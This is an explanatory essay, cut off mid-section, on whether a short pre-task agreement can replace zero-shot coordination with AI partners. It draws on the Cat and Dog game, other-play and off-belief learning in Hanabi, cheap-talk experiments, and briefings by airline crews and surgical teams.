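# Can a brief explicit agreement replace zero-shot coordination with AI partners?

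## Three ways to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building AI agents that work well with an unfamiliar partner, whether a person or another program, without practicing together or agreeing on anything about the task beforehand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem and gave the example of self-driving cars from rival firms, which have to deal with one another in new traffic situations every day. People in the same position usually talk first. Airline crews and surgical teams, for example, hold a short briefing before a task to settle roles, signals and plans. Whether such an exchange could also make AI agents predictable partners depends on how much an agreement helps and how much harm it does when it fails, both of which can be measured in a very small game.

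### Cat and Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a two-player game that later papers call Cat and Dog. The players, Alice and Bob, share one score. Alice sees an animal, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, that a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light that Bob can see or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can instead remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but subtracts 5 points. Or she can end the game for 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob either guesses the animal or quits for 0.5 points. A right guess adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 10.

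Suppose Alice and Bob have never spoken, and Alice turns the light on for a cat. Bob has no reason to prefer either reading of the light, so if he guesses, he is right half the time and the signal is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that many current language models signal with the light anyway. Removing the wall instead earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain. This is a safe fallback, an action that gives a moderate result whatever the partner believes about signals. But if Alice tells Bob beforehand that "light on means cat," he reads the signal correctly, and the pair score 10 because the light is free.

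But Bob may mishear or forget the sentence. If he decodes the light correctly with probability q, the pair's expected payoff is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10. This beats the fallback of taking down the wall only when q is above 0.75. The agreement's expected payoff is 8 at q = 0.9, but it falls to 4 at q = 0.7, which is worse than the fallback. Hu and colleagues did not compute this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs.

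The less the fallback reduces the payoff, relative to a misunderstanding, the more reliable an agreement must be to be worth using. A misunderstanding turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10, a difference of 20, while the fallback reduces the payoff by 5, so the agreement breaks even at an error rate of 5/20, or 25 percent. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) describes a card version in which a right guess wins $5 and showing the card costs $1. If a wrong guess wins nothing, the break-even error rate is 20 percent, so Bob has to be right more than 80 percent of the time.

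It also matters how Bob fails if he hasn't taken in Alice's sentence. Let p be the probability that he has. If he otherwise gets it backwards, p must exceed 0.75. If he otherwise forgets it and guesses, he is still right half the time, so p need only exceed 0.5. If he notices that he doesn't know and quits for a reward of 0.5, p need only exceed about 0.47.

### Where arbitrary conventions come from

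"Light on means cat" is a convention, which is a regularity that partners follow because each expects the other to, even though a different one would have worked as well. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in his 1969 book *Convention*. The standard example is which side of the road people drive on.

AI agents pick up conventions too, often by accident. The usual way to train them for cooperative tasks is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This does little harm in purely competitive two-player games such as chess, where any optimal strategy is as good as any other, but it can cause failures when agents must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis et al., 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid colliding. Each training run settles at random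 on swerving left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

Cross-play exposes the fault by pairing agents that were trained independently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure. Researchers train the same algorithm several times from different random starting points, pair every agent with every other, and record the scores in a square table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. A large gap between the two averages means that the agents depend on conventions from their own training. When Hu and colleagues ran self-play ten times on Cat and Dog, about half the cells in the table held 10 and the others held −10.

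### Two training rules that avoid them

Other-play, the remedy in the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues, uses a game's symmetries, meaning relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with their own copies, but two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Because the nine levers are interchangeable, strangers have no way to single out the same one, so other-play agents pull the tenth, which both can identify, and earn 0.9.

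In every training episode, other-play relabels the game at random for each agent, using the game's known symmetries. Ordinary self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. A strategy that depends on one particular lever among nine does badly on that average. Signalling with the light in Cat and Dog fails for the same reason, since swapping "on" and "off" changes nothing else in the game.

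However, someone has to specify the symmetries for other-play, and they don't rule out every arbitrary code. In the card game Hanabi, one other-play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are shuffled.

Off-belief learning, from the 2021 paper, changes how an agent interprets what it sees. The agent chooses each move as if all past moves came from a fixed, known policy and all future moves will follow the policy it is learning. If the fixed policy is random play, Bob treats a lit bulb as the act of a random player, so it tells him nothing about the animal. Guessing is then worth 0 and quitting is worth 0.5, so he quits. Alice therefore gets 0.5 for turning on the light, 1 for quitting and 5 for removing the wall, because Bob can then see which animal it is, whoever removed the wall. She removes it. Off-belief agents scored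 5 in both self-play and cross-play.

The split between past and future is essential. An older approach, cognitive hierarchies, trains its first level to best respond to a partner who plays at random throughout the game. An Alice trained that way quits for 1, because a random Bob would ignore the animal even if he saw it.

Developers can repeat off-belief learning with the new policy in place of the random one, so that a level-2 agent interprets its partner's moves as those of a level-1 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has a single solution once the starting policy and one training setting are fixed, so two teams that use the same choices should get matching agents even if they train separately. Conventions return at the higher levels, but they develop from the level below rather than from chance differences between training runs.

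### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard or a completed stack returns one. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team has no lives left, or when everyone has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but under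 the published rules it falls to 0 if the team loses all its lives.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark because hints are scarce. Players can give at most 29 hints, too few to convey the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need, so good players give hints extra meaning. If a partner points to a single red card when other hints looked more useful, the card is probably playable now. That inference depends on how the player expects the partner to use hints, which can differ between partners.

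The 2021 paper compared training methods on two-player Hanabi. The human proxy in the last column is a model trained on human games from an online platform.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (an algorithm called SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

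The self-play agents came from an earlier study with different networks, so their row is only roughly comparable. The level-1 agents use no conventions and still score nearly 21. That score is something like the wall in Cat and Dog, the result available to partners who take every hint at face value. Conventions add about three points when both partners share them, but can lower the score by twenty when they do not.

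A small trial with people for the 2020 paper showed the same pattern. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 and 85 percent with the self-play agent.

### How much agreement "zero-shot" allows

In zero-shot coordination, partners cannot agree on anything about the particular task, but their designers can agree on a good deal about the general approach. The 2020 paper framed the problem as choosing a learning rule for all designers to adopt when they cannot coordinate on any specific game. Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not random seeds, parameters or code.

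It is hard to keep zero-shot coordination free of conventions. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play can leave several strategies tied for best but incompatible with one another, and that the optimal fix is for every player to break ties by the same rule. A tie-breaking rule chosen arbitrarily in advance is itself a convention, which the field had set out to avoid. The researchers suspected that such ties, rather than a failure of training, might explain an eight-point gap between self-play and cross-play scores for plain other-play agents in Hanabi.

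Designers who agree on a learning rule can implement it differently and still produce agents that coordinate. Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of an other-play program that differed in network design and coding details, as versions from separate teams would. They trained each version eight times and kept the 11 versions that played competently. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. The test covered one game and one learning rule. Both designers also have to use the agreed rule. Lucas and Allen (2022) found in *Any-Play* that other-play and off-belief agents do worse with partners whose designers used some other algorithm.

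The alternatives lie on a scale of how much is shared in advance. Two designers might share only a principle, such as avoiding arbitrary signals, or they might share an algorithm, with or without a tie-breaking rule. Further along, their agents might share a convention for one task, such as the meaning of a light. At the far end, the designers train the agents together, and the agents share everything. A briefing's subject puts it fairly far along this scale, since it concerns the task at hand, but it settles only a few points and leaves each partner's other habits unchanged.

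An agent can coordinate with an unfamiliar partner in three ways. It can make an agreement with the partner beforehand. It can adapt to the partner's conventions over a few attempts, which researchers call few-shot adaptation. Or it can do neither and use a policy meant to work with any suitable partner, produced by other-play, off-belief learning or training with varied partners.

In Cat and Dog, partners who adapt to each other lose points while they learn. Suppose Alice signals from the start and keeps her code fixed, and Bob learns it from the outcome of the first game. They average 0 in that game and score 10 in each later one, for a total of 10(n − 1) over n games. The wall yields 5n and a working agreement yields 10n, so adaptation matches the wall after two games and beats it from the third. One partner must keep their behaviour stable, because if both change their code after a failure,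 they will fail to coordinate again.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a way to speed up such learning by separating what an agent knows about the task from what it knows about its partner. One module identifies moves that could be good with some partner, and a second, specific to each partner, chooses among them. With a new partner, the agent relearns only the second module. In a block-placing game, the researchers trained the task module with six partners and tested it with six others, and the agent adapted faster than systems without the separation. It still needs repeated play with each new partner, which isn't possible for strangers who work together on only one patient or one flight.

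### Why costless words can bind

Alice gives up nothing by saying "light on means cat", and nobody can force her to stick to it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains when they can carry information. If two players want opposite things, any message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, so the listener should ignore it. If they want the same thing, the speaker gains nothing by misleading the listener. Once Alice thinks Bob believes her, turning the light on for a cat is her own best move, so her promise needs no enforcement.

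Even so, Bob doesn't have to believe the sentence. If he treats it as noise, Alice has no reason to keep to it, and Crawford notes that this "babbling" outcome persists even between players with identical interests. A common language helps them escape it, because the ordinary meaning of the words gives them a reason to prefer one message to another even though sending a message doesn't change the payoffs.

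Cooper, DeJong and colleagues ran the classic experiment, reported in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). In one game, two players each chose between a safe action, which paid the same whatever the other did, and a risky one, which paid more but only if both chose it. According to Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, pairs reached the better outcome 0 percent of the time without communication, 53 percent when one player could announce an intention and 91 percent when both could. (According to the original paper's abstract, two-way communication "always" leads to the better outcome.) A single announcement informs the listener, but the speaker can't tell whether it has had any effect. A reply reassures the speaker, which is an argument for briefings in which both sides speak.

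Later experiments gave mixed results. Ellingsen and Östling report that a repeat with the same kind of payoffs went from 2 percent without talk to 70 percent with two-way talk, while a slightly different game reached only 19 percent with two-way talk. The difference may lie in what a cautious player wants the partner to do. Suppose both players earn 9 if both take the risk and 7 if both play safe, but if only one takes the risk, that player gets nothing and the other earns 8. Someone who intends to play safe still gains a point by talking the partner into the risk, so the partner has little reason to believe the message "I will take the risk." The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990. It doesn't apply to Cat and Dog, where Alice and Bob share one score.

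When players' interests partly conflict, letting both send messages can work less well than letting only one do so. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match but each prefers a different match. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that one-way messages were the most effective. Ellingsen and Östling give the coordination rates as 48 percent without messages, 95 percent when one player sent them and 55 percent when both did.

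Announcing choices in advance can also help larger groups. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine people each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. In the harder of two games, everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7. Choosing 1 always paid 70 cents, but choosing 7 paid only 10 cents if anyone chose 1. Letting all nine announce a number first helped groups move towards the best outcome, though they did not all announce the same number.

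### Where an agreement can fail

The same four questions apply to a cockpit briefing and a program's instruction file, and Cat and Dog gives a rough estimate for each question.

In the earlier calculation, q represents whether the partners understood the agreement. Bob's ability to repeat Alice's sentence is weak evidence that he understood it, but what he does when the bulb lights up is much better evidence.

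Alice can fail to follow the agreement as easily as Bob can. If she sends the agreed signal 90 percent of the time and he reads it correctly 90 percent of the time, he guesses right in 82 percent of games, including the few in which their errors cancel out, and the pair's average score is 6.4. At 85 percent each, the average is 4.9, slightly worse than the wall.

The benefit depends on how many games the agreement covers. Suppose it applies in half of all games and the partners use the wall in the rest. They then get half the benefit, and the threshold stays at 0.75, as long as both know which games the agreement covers. If a rabbit turns up and only Alice realises that the agreement doesn't cover rabbits, Bob will take a dark bulb to mean a dog.

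Alice's sentence also relies on shared background. It can be short because Bob knows English, knows what a cat is and is watching the same bulb. She never told him what a dark bulb means, so he had to work that out himself.

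## Airline crews who have never flown together

Airline pilots often meet for the first time when preparing to fly together. Airlines schedule each pilot and each aircraft separately, so crews keep changing. Harvard Magazine's *Cockpit Teamwork* describes research by the psychologist J. Richard Hackman, who worked with colleagues to gather data from more than 300 crews at ten airlines. Hackman argued that crews who stay together are safer, but keeping them together would cost an airline millions of dollars in lost flexibility. Pilots' unions also prefer the current system because it gives pilots more choice over their schedules. Newly paired pilots therefore face something close to zero-shot coordination, except that they have years of similar training and hold a briefing before they fly.

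### What pilots share before they meet

Most airliners have a captain and a first officer. On each flight, one is the flying pilot, who handles the controls. The other is the monitoring pilot, who runs the checklists, makes set announcements called callouts, and challenges the flying pilot's mistakes. They usually swap these jobs from one flight to the next, but the captain is in command either way.

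Standing procedures, conventions that an airline or regulator fixes in advance for everyone, settle how the two jobs fit together. On most airliners, only the captain can reach the control that steers the aircraft on the ground. So when it is the first officer's turn to fly, the captain taxis to the runway, the first officer takes over as the takeoff roll begins, and the captain takes the controls back after touchdown. The pilots don't have to negotiate any of this, or agree that the monitoring pilot will call out "1,000 feet" on the way down. Another height might have worked as well, but the flying pilot expects this one and can notice if the call doesn't come. It is as if an employer had taught Alice and Bob what the light means before either knew who the other would be.

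Pilots also have to show that they can carry out the procedures. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the requirements of the time. Captains took a proficiency test every six months and a check on a regular flight every year, and first officers took a proficiency test every year. Both had to qualify again for each new type of aircraft and each new position.

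Even so, crews do not always follow the procedures. The NTSB reviewed 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions, and identified 302 errors, 73 of them procedural, such as a missing callout or an incomplete checklist. In 31 of the accidents, a crew member failed to catch or challenge someone else's mistake. In Detroit in 1990, the two pilots of a DC-9 had almost reversed their roles while taxiing in poor visibility. They strayed onto an active runway, where a Boeing 727 taking off hit their aircraft.

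### A briefing, item by item

Standing procedures cannot cover the day's weather or a closed taxiway, so pilots brief each other before each departure and arrival. *Rethinking the Briefing* (Loudon and Moriarty, 2017) describes the format that Alaska Airlines adopted after a year of development.

The pilots first prepare in silence, each checking the weather, notices about the airport and route, their electronic documents, their instruments and the route in the flight computer. They used to read much of this aloud, but the airline found no data showing that automatically loaded systems still needed a spoken check.

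The flying pilot then opens the briefing by asking the monitoring pilot, "What are our threats?" To answer, the monitoring pilot must already have thought about the flight. The two agree on a countermeasure for each threat, and they carry a card listing common threats in case they forget one. On a difficult arrival, this can be the longest part of the briefing.

Next, the flying pilot explains the plan for the departure or approach. The explanation can be short if the crew is making its tenth arrival of the month at the same airport in the same sunny weather, but it needs much more detail at an unfamiliar airport in poor weather.

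The pilots finish with what the airline calls "considerations", in which they repeat the main threats and countermeasures and go over what the monitoring pilot must do if a threat appears. Loudon and Moriarty put the threats at the beginning and the end because people best remember what they hear first and last. They also draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's work on rapid decisions, in which experts recognise a familiar pattern and act on it instead of comparing options. A pilot who has just talked through a warning sign and the response to it should recognise the sign sooner.

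### Briefings recited by rote

Alaska Airlines changed its briefing format after another company's accident. On 14 August 2013, a UPS cargo plane flew into the ground while approaching Birmingham, Alabama, at night, killing both pilots. The investigators blamed the crew for continuing an unstable approach and failing to monitor their altitude. According to Loudon and Moriarty, the cockpit recording shows that the flying pilot covered every required item in the arrival briefing. But the pilots had not discussed what made this arrival dangerous. They were tired, the runway was short and had limited lighting, the cloud base was unpredictable, and crews seldom fly the type of approach they were using. In the newer format, the monitoring pilot would have had to name such threats first, and the two could have agreed on what would make them abandon the approach, though it is impossible to know whether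 that would have saved them.

Alaska Airlines then compared its own briefings with its safety records, which included voluntary reports, flight data and notes by observers on regular flights. It found that crew errors were linked to the quality and content of the briefings before them, and that many crews were skipping required items. Over the years, airlines had added items that seemed too important to leave out, until the briefing became a long speech by one pilot that was much the same for every flight. Some crews recited all of it and learned only afterwards that they had concentrated on the wrong things.

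This failure differs from the one in Cat and Dog, where Bob might mishear Alice's sentence. Pilots can understand every word of a rote briefing and still gain nothing, because it repeats what they already know and leaves less time for new information. After the change, 84 percent of responses to a survey of the airline's pilots were favourable. This is evidence that pilots accepted the new format, but not that they made fewer errors.

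### Crew resource management

For much of aviation's history, airlines trained and tested pilots as individuals, and some discouraged junior pilots from speaking up. Foushee, in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), notes that under one major airline's 1952 guidelines, first officers were not supposed to correct the captain's errors. In a 1971 simulator study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach in bad weather. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over.

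Several accidents in the late 1970s drew attention to the problem. In 1977, the captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began taking off at Tenerife while another jumbo jet was still on the runway, and more than 500 people died. The National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination* attributes the decision partly to poor radio reception, fatigue and time pressure. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew near Portland, Oregon, became so preoccupied with a minor mechanical fault that their aircraft ran out of fuel. Investigators saw the accident as part of a recurring breakdown in teamwork.

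NASA researchers were reaching similar conclusions. Foushee recounts a review of jet accidents worldwide between 1968 and 1976 that found more than 60 in which poor crew coordination played a significant role. In another project, Ruffell Smith had Boeing 747 crews fly a simulated trip from New York to London. An oil-pressure problem forced them to shut down an engine, and they had to choose where to land while dealing with a hydraulic failure, bad weather and a cabin crew member who kept interrupting. Most of their problems came from poor coordination rather than a lack of technical skill.

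Foushee and Manos later analysed the recordings from that simulation. Crews that more often acknowledged what their colleagues told them made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that acknowledgements prevent errors, since a crew that is coping well also has more time to reply. But Foushee describes a flight on which silence misled the crew. When an alarm sounded, the flight engineer asked whether the captain wanted it switched off, took his silence as a yes, and disabled it. The captain thought the alarm had stopped because it was false, and learned only after landing that it had been real.

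Crew resource management, the training that grew out of this work, covers communication, leadership and the use of everyone's knowledge. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation*, note that the Dutch airline KLM was already teaching human factors in the late 1970s. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) trace the wider interest to a workshop that NASA held with the industry in 1979. United Airlines launched its course in 1981. According to Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, the course borrowed heavily from corporate management training, with psychological tests and games unrelated to flying, and pilots dismissed it as "charm school". Later courses dealt more directly with work in the cockpit. Many airlines also had crews fly a complete trip in a simulator,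 including an emergency, without the instructor intervening.

There is good evidence that the training changes crew members' attitudes, and some evidence that it changes their behaviour. The National Academies chapter reports highly significant changes in attitudes and improved behaviour on regular flights. It also says that courses work best when they teach concrete behaviours, the airline supports them and pilots repeat them. *Team Training in High-risk Contexts* also links the training to better communication, decisions and error management.

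The effect on accident rates is much harder to establish because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of crew performance. The death rate for US airline passengers fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures the NTSB cites. But half of that fall had come by 1979–85, when only a few airlines offered the training, and aircraft were also becoming more reliable.

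Lapses in teamwork also continued after the training began. In 1997 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of the accidents, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not correctly applied the principles of crew resource management. Before a 1994 crash in Charlotte that killed 37 people, for example, the captain gave a wrong order during a sudden change in the wind and the first officer did not question it. These figures don't measure how many accidents the training prevented.

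### The first minutes of a new crew

A captain can encourage people to speak up, or discourage them, at the first meeting. *Behavioral Characteristics of Effective Crew Leaders* (Ginnett, 1989) compares how effective and less effective captains formed their crews on regular flights. According to the National Academies chapter, Ginnett's original 1987 study used captains whom expert observers had rated as either outstanding or deficient at leadership and coordination. Ginnett followed their crews from the first briefing through a three-day trip, and could predict a crew's overall performance from how the captain behaved in that briefing.

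The effective captains created a friendly atmosphere, invited open communication, made each person's role clear and treated the cabin staff as part of the crew. The others went wrong in various ways, but none of them turned the group into a team. Crew members learn from the briefing what kind of partner the captain will be, including whether the captain will welcome a correction. Little of what set the effective captains apart concerned the route or the weather. However, the experts had already picked out the good captains, so a good briefing may be a sign of a good captain rather than the reason the crew did well. A weak captain who copied the briefing might not get the same result.

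Expert raters found a similar association when they scored more than 10,000 real and simulated flight segments at several airlines and military units, according to the National Academies chapter. At two airlines with comparable data, good briefings were among the most common reasons for a superior rating, and at one of them inadequate briefings were among the most common reasons for a poor one. However, the raters assessed the briefing as part of the crew's performance, so part of the association comes from the scoring method. One airline's skills list, published in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Examples of CRM Behavioural Marker systems, as used in industry*, defines an effective briefing as one that sets an open tone, seeks input, outlines the plan and allocates tasks.

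Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012), in *Setting the tone*, studied conversation in more detail. They filmed 18 newly formed two-pilot crews in a simulator from arrival until takeoff clearance, which took 17 minutes on average. The participants were licensed pilots on a university course, and none had flown as part of a crew before. Two coders recorded which of ten kinds of remark, such as commands, questions and answers, occurred in each ten-second interval. Software then searched for sequences of remarks that recurred more often than chance would predict. An instructor also watched each simulated flight and rated the crew. Seven crews were classed as effective and 11 as less effective.

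The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they made any kind of remark. But the less effective crews produced 75 instances of recurring sequences in which only one pilot spoke, about seven per crew, while the effective crews produced 11, fewer than two per crew. Most of the instances came from the monitoring pilots, who would ask a question or point something out, wait for a response and then answer themselves. The researchers had suspected that domineering flying pilots were responsible. The effective crews' exchanges also varied less in length and complexity.

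Two other predictions were not confirmed, as effective crews did not use recurring sequences significantly more often, and the evidence that they used fewer distinct sequences was not significant. The study was small, and the instructors' ratings covered the same 17 minutes, so a lively conversation could have raised the ratings directly. Still, the result fits the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, in which messages from both players worked better than an announcement by one.

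### What flying together adds to a briefing

A NASA study suggests that it makes a difference whether pilots have flown together before, which would mean that standing procedures and a briefing don't give them everything they need. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) designed the study, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, to measure the effects of fatigue. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a realistic simulated trip that included a mechanical fault. Half had finished a three-day series of short flights two or three hours earlier, and the other half had been off for at least three days.

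The crews who had just come off duty were more tired, as expected, but an expert observer generally rated their performance as better, and they talked to each other more. The most likely explanation is that they had got to know each other's habits. According to the NTSB, the researchers found that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not. However, the three days of work had also given the tired crews recent flying practice, which may account for some of their advantage.

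The NTSB looked for the same effect in its accident records. It had enough information on only 15 of the 37 accidents to establish whether the captain and first officer were on their first day together, and on 16 to establish whether they were on their first flight together. For comparison, it asked four airlines how long crews stayed together in one month of 1993, and estimated how often a flight or day would be a crew's first together.

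| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with known crew history | 44% (7 of 16) | 73% (11 of 15) |
| Major airline 1, all operations | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2, all operations | 3.9% | Not available |
| Small passenger airline, all operations | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline, all operations | 7.1% | Not available |

Taken at face value, these figures mean a crew's first flight was between 7 and 27 times as likely as a later one to end in an accident of this kind. But the numbers are small and most of the records are incomplete. If none of the accidents with missing information happened to new crews, first flights would account for 7 of the 37 accidents, or 19 percent, which is still above their share of normal operations at all four airlines. First days would account for 11, or 30 percent, about the same as in normal operations at the small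 passenger airline.

The comparison also depends on how long crews usually stay together. The NTSB's estimates imply an average of about 15 days at the first major airline and just over three at the small passenger airline, but Harvard Magazine reports that crews typically stay together for one or two days. If that were true of the airlines in the accident records, at least half of all flying days would be a crew's first, and the 73 percent figure would be much less striking. The magazine also reports that crews get into most of their trouble on the first flight of their first day, but the NTSB's figure for first flights is below half.

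Other differences between the crews, such as experience, may also have mattered. More than half of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in the job, and a newcomer is more likely to be flying with an unfamiliar captain. But the simulator study and the accident records have different weaknesses, and both suggest that new crews do worse. Pilots seem to learn things about each other in a few days of working together that a briefing doesn't cover.

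### An AI partner without the common training

Before an approach, a captain can say, "If we're not stable at 1,000 feet, call it and I'll go around." The sentence can be short because the first officer already knows what counts as stable, which words to use, and what each of them does once the captain abandons the landing. Both have practised going around, and examiners have watched them do it. Without that background, the captain would have to explain most of an operating manual and still wouldn't know whether the first officer could follow it under pressure.

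An AI partner may have some of this background. A developer could train an agent on an airline's procedures and test it regularly in a simulator, as airlines do with pilots. The captain's sentence might then work as intended. An agent that had only read the manual might explain the sentence correctly and still miss the call at 1,000 feet. A general-purpose agent in a field with no standing procedures would have even less background. The studies of airline crews cannot show how well a briefing would work in that case, because every pilot in them was already licensed.

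## Briefings in operating theatres and what they do to shared expectations

The airline studies cannot separate the effect of a good briefing from the effect of a good captain. The evidence from surgery is better, because researchers have introduced briefings in hospitals and simulators and compared teams that held them with teams that did not. Surgical teams also change constantly, sometimes during an operation, and their members come from different professions.

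People usually argue that briefings align team members' expectations and that this alignment improves the work. Psychologists call the overlap between team members' expectations about the task, the equipment and each other a shared mental model. Both claims need evidence, because team members can still expect different things after a briefing, or agree completely on a plan that makes no difference to the patient.

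### Measuring agreement within a team

Researchers measure the overlap by asking team members the same questions separately and comparing their answers. Some use rating scales for beliefs and expectations. Others have people compare pairs of concepts, which shows how each person organises what they know.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, distinguish similarity, which is how closely team members' answers match each other, from accuracy, which is how closely they match a correct answer, such as an expert's. For a pure convention like "light on means cat", only similarity matters. But a team in an operating theatre also needs accuracy, because agreeing about a patient's allergy doesn't help if everyone is wrong.

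Team members don't all need to know the same things. A surgeon can leave the drug doses to the anaesthetist as long as each knows what the other is handling. Researchers call it a transactive memory system when people hold different knowledge and know who knows what.

Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, studied 20 surgical teams from two Auckland hospitals. Each team had two surgeons, an anaesthetist, an anaesthetic technician and two nurses. The teams performed two simulated emergency operations, one for a stab wound to the abdomen and one for a perforated organ. Before each operation, each member read a summary of the case and, without discussion, sorted 20 cards on a computer. Each card named a task, such as inserting a urinary catheter. Members put the tasks in order and chose which group (surgery,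 anaesthesia or nursing) was primarily responsible for making sure each one happened. The study used these answers to measure how similar the members' mental models were.

The researchers then compared every pair of people in a team. For the order of tasks, they divided the difference between the two positions by 19, the largest difference possible, and subtracted the result from 1. If a surgeon puts a task third and a nurse puts it seventh, the pair scores 1 − 4/19, or 79 percent. For responsibility, a pair scored 100 percent if they chose the same group and 0 percent if they did not.

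Teams averaged 87 percent on order and 70 percent on responsibility. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because under the same scoring rules random answers would average about 65 percent on order and 33 percent on responsibility, where there were three groups to choose from.

Everyone agreed that the surgeons make the incision. But agreement on when to tell the intensive care unit about the stabbed patient was 57 percent, lower than random orderings would produce. Most of the surgeons would have called at the start, while most of the nurses and anaesthesia staff would have waited until the second half of the operation. Agreement on who checks that the patient is in the right position on the table was 38 percent in one case and 39 percent in the other, barely above chance, and each of the three groups tended to name itself.

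Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams*, found a similar pattern among 106 staff at three Dutch hospitals, who ranked four professions by their responsibility for each of 23 tasks. They agreed on clearly defined tasks, such as those that protocols cover, and differed on the rest. Staff also knew some professions better than others. Operation assistants, who hand instruments to the surgeon or fetch supplies, correctly answered 83 percent of questions about surgeons' training and work but only 66 percent of those about anaesthetists'. Only about a fifth of the invited staff responded, and those interested in teamwork may have been more likely to do so.

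As in the cockpit, standing procedures seem to settle much of the work in advance. A briefing can add more for tasks like positioning the patient, where several people could take responsibility and nobody has decided who will.

### Do teams that agree perform better?

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, which covers both shared mental models and transactive memory. They found that team cognition had a strong positive relationship with team performance. It also helped to predict performance after they accounted for team members' motivation and behaviour towards each other.

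For scale, *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) reports a pooled correlation of 0.42 between performance and information sharing, a related but separate measure. That is about 18 percent of the variation in performance between teams.

Later reviews support the overall link but disagree about which kind of knowledge matters most. In the 2010 analysis, performance was more closely related to knowledge that team members divided among themselves than to knowledge they had in common. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) added newer studies and found the reverse. *Conditioning team cognition*, an analysis of 107 studies, found that team cognition matters most when a team's composition, leadership, structure and technology do little to support good performance. Many partners who have just met may be in this situation.

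None of this shows that aligning a team's expectations will improve its work. Experienced people may both perform better and agree more because they know the job. Good teamwork may also produce agreement, since people who work together smoothly learn what to expect from each other. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe the influence as running in both directions. Raters' impressions may also inflate the correlation, as they may have in the airline studies.

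Even if agreement improves performance, the correlation doesn't show how the teams came to agree. Years of shared training might produce a kind of agreement that a two-minute briefing can't. To find out what a briefing does, researchers have to brief some teams and not others.

### A trial of briefings before anaesthesia

Neuhaus, Schäfer and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a semi-structured briefing on the management of adverse events*, tested a semi-structured briefing in a simulator with 37 pairs, each an anaesthetist and an anaesthesia nurse. They randomly assigned 19 pairs to hold the briefing before putting the patient to sleep and 18 to follow their usual routine. They lost the data from one of the 18 to a faulty recording.

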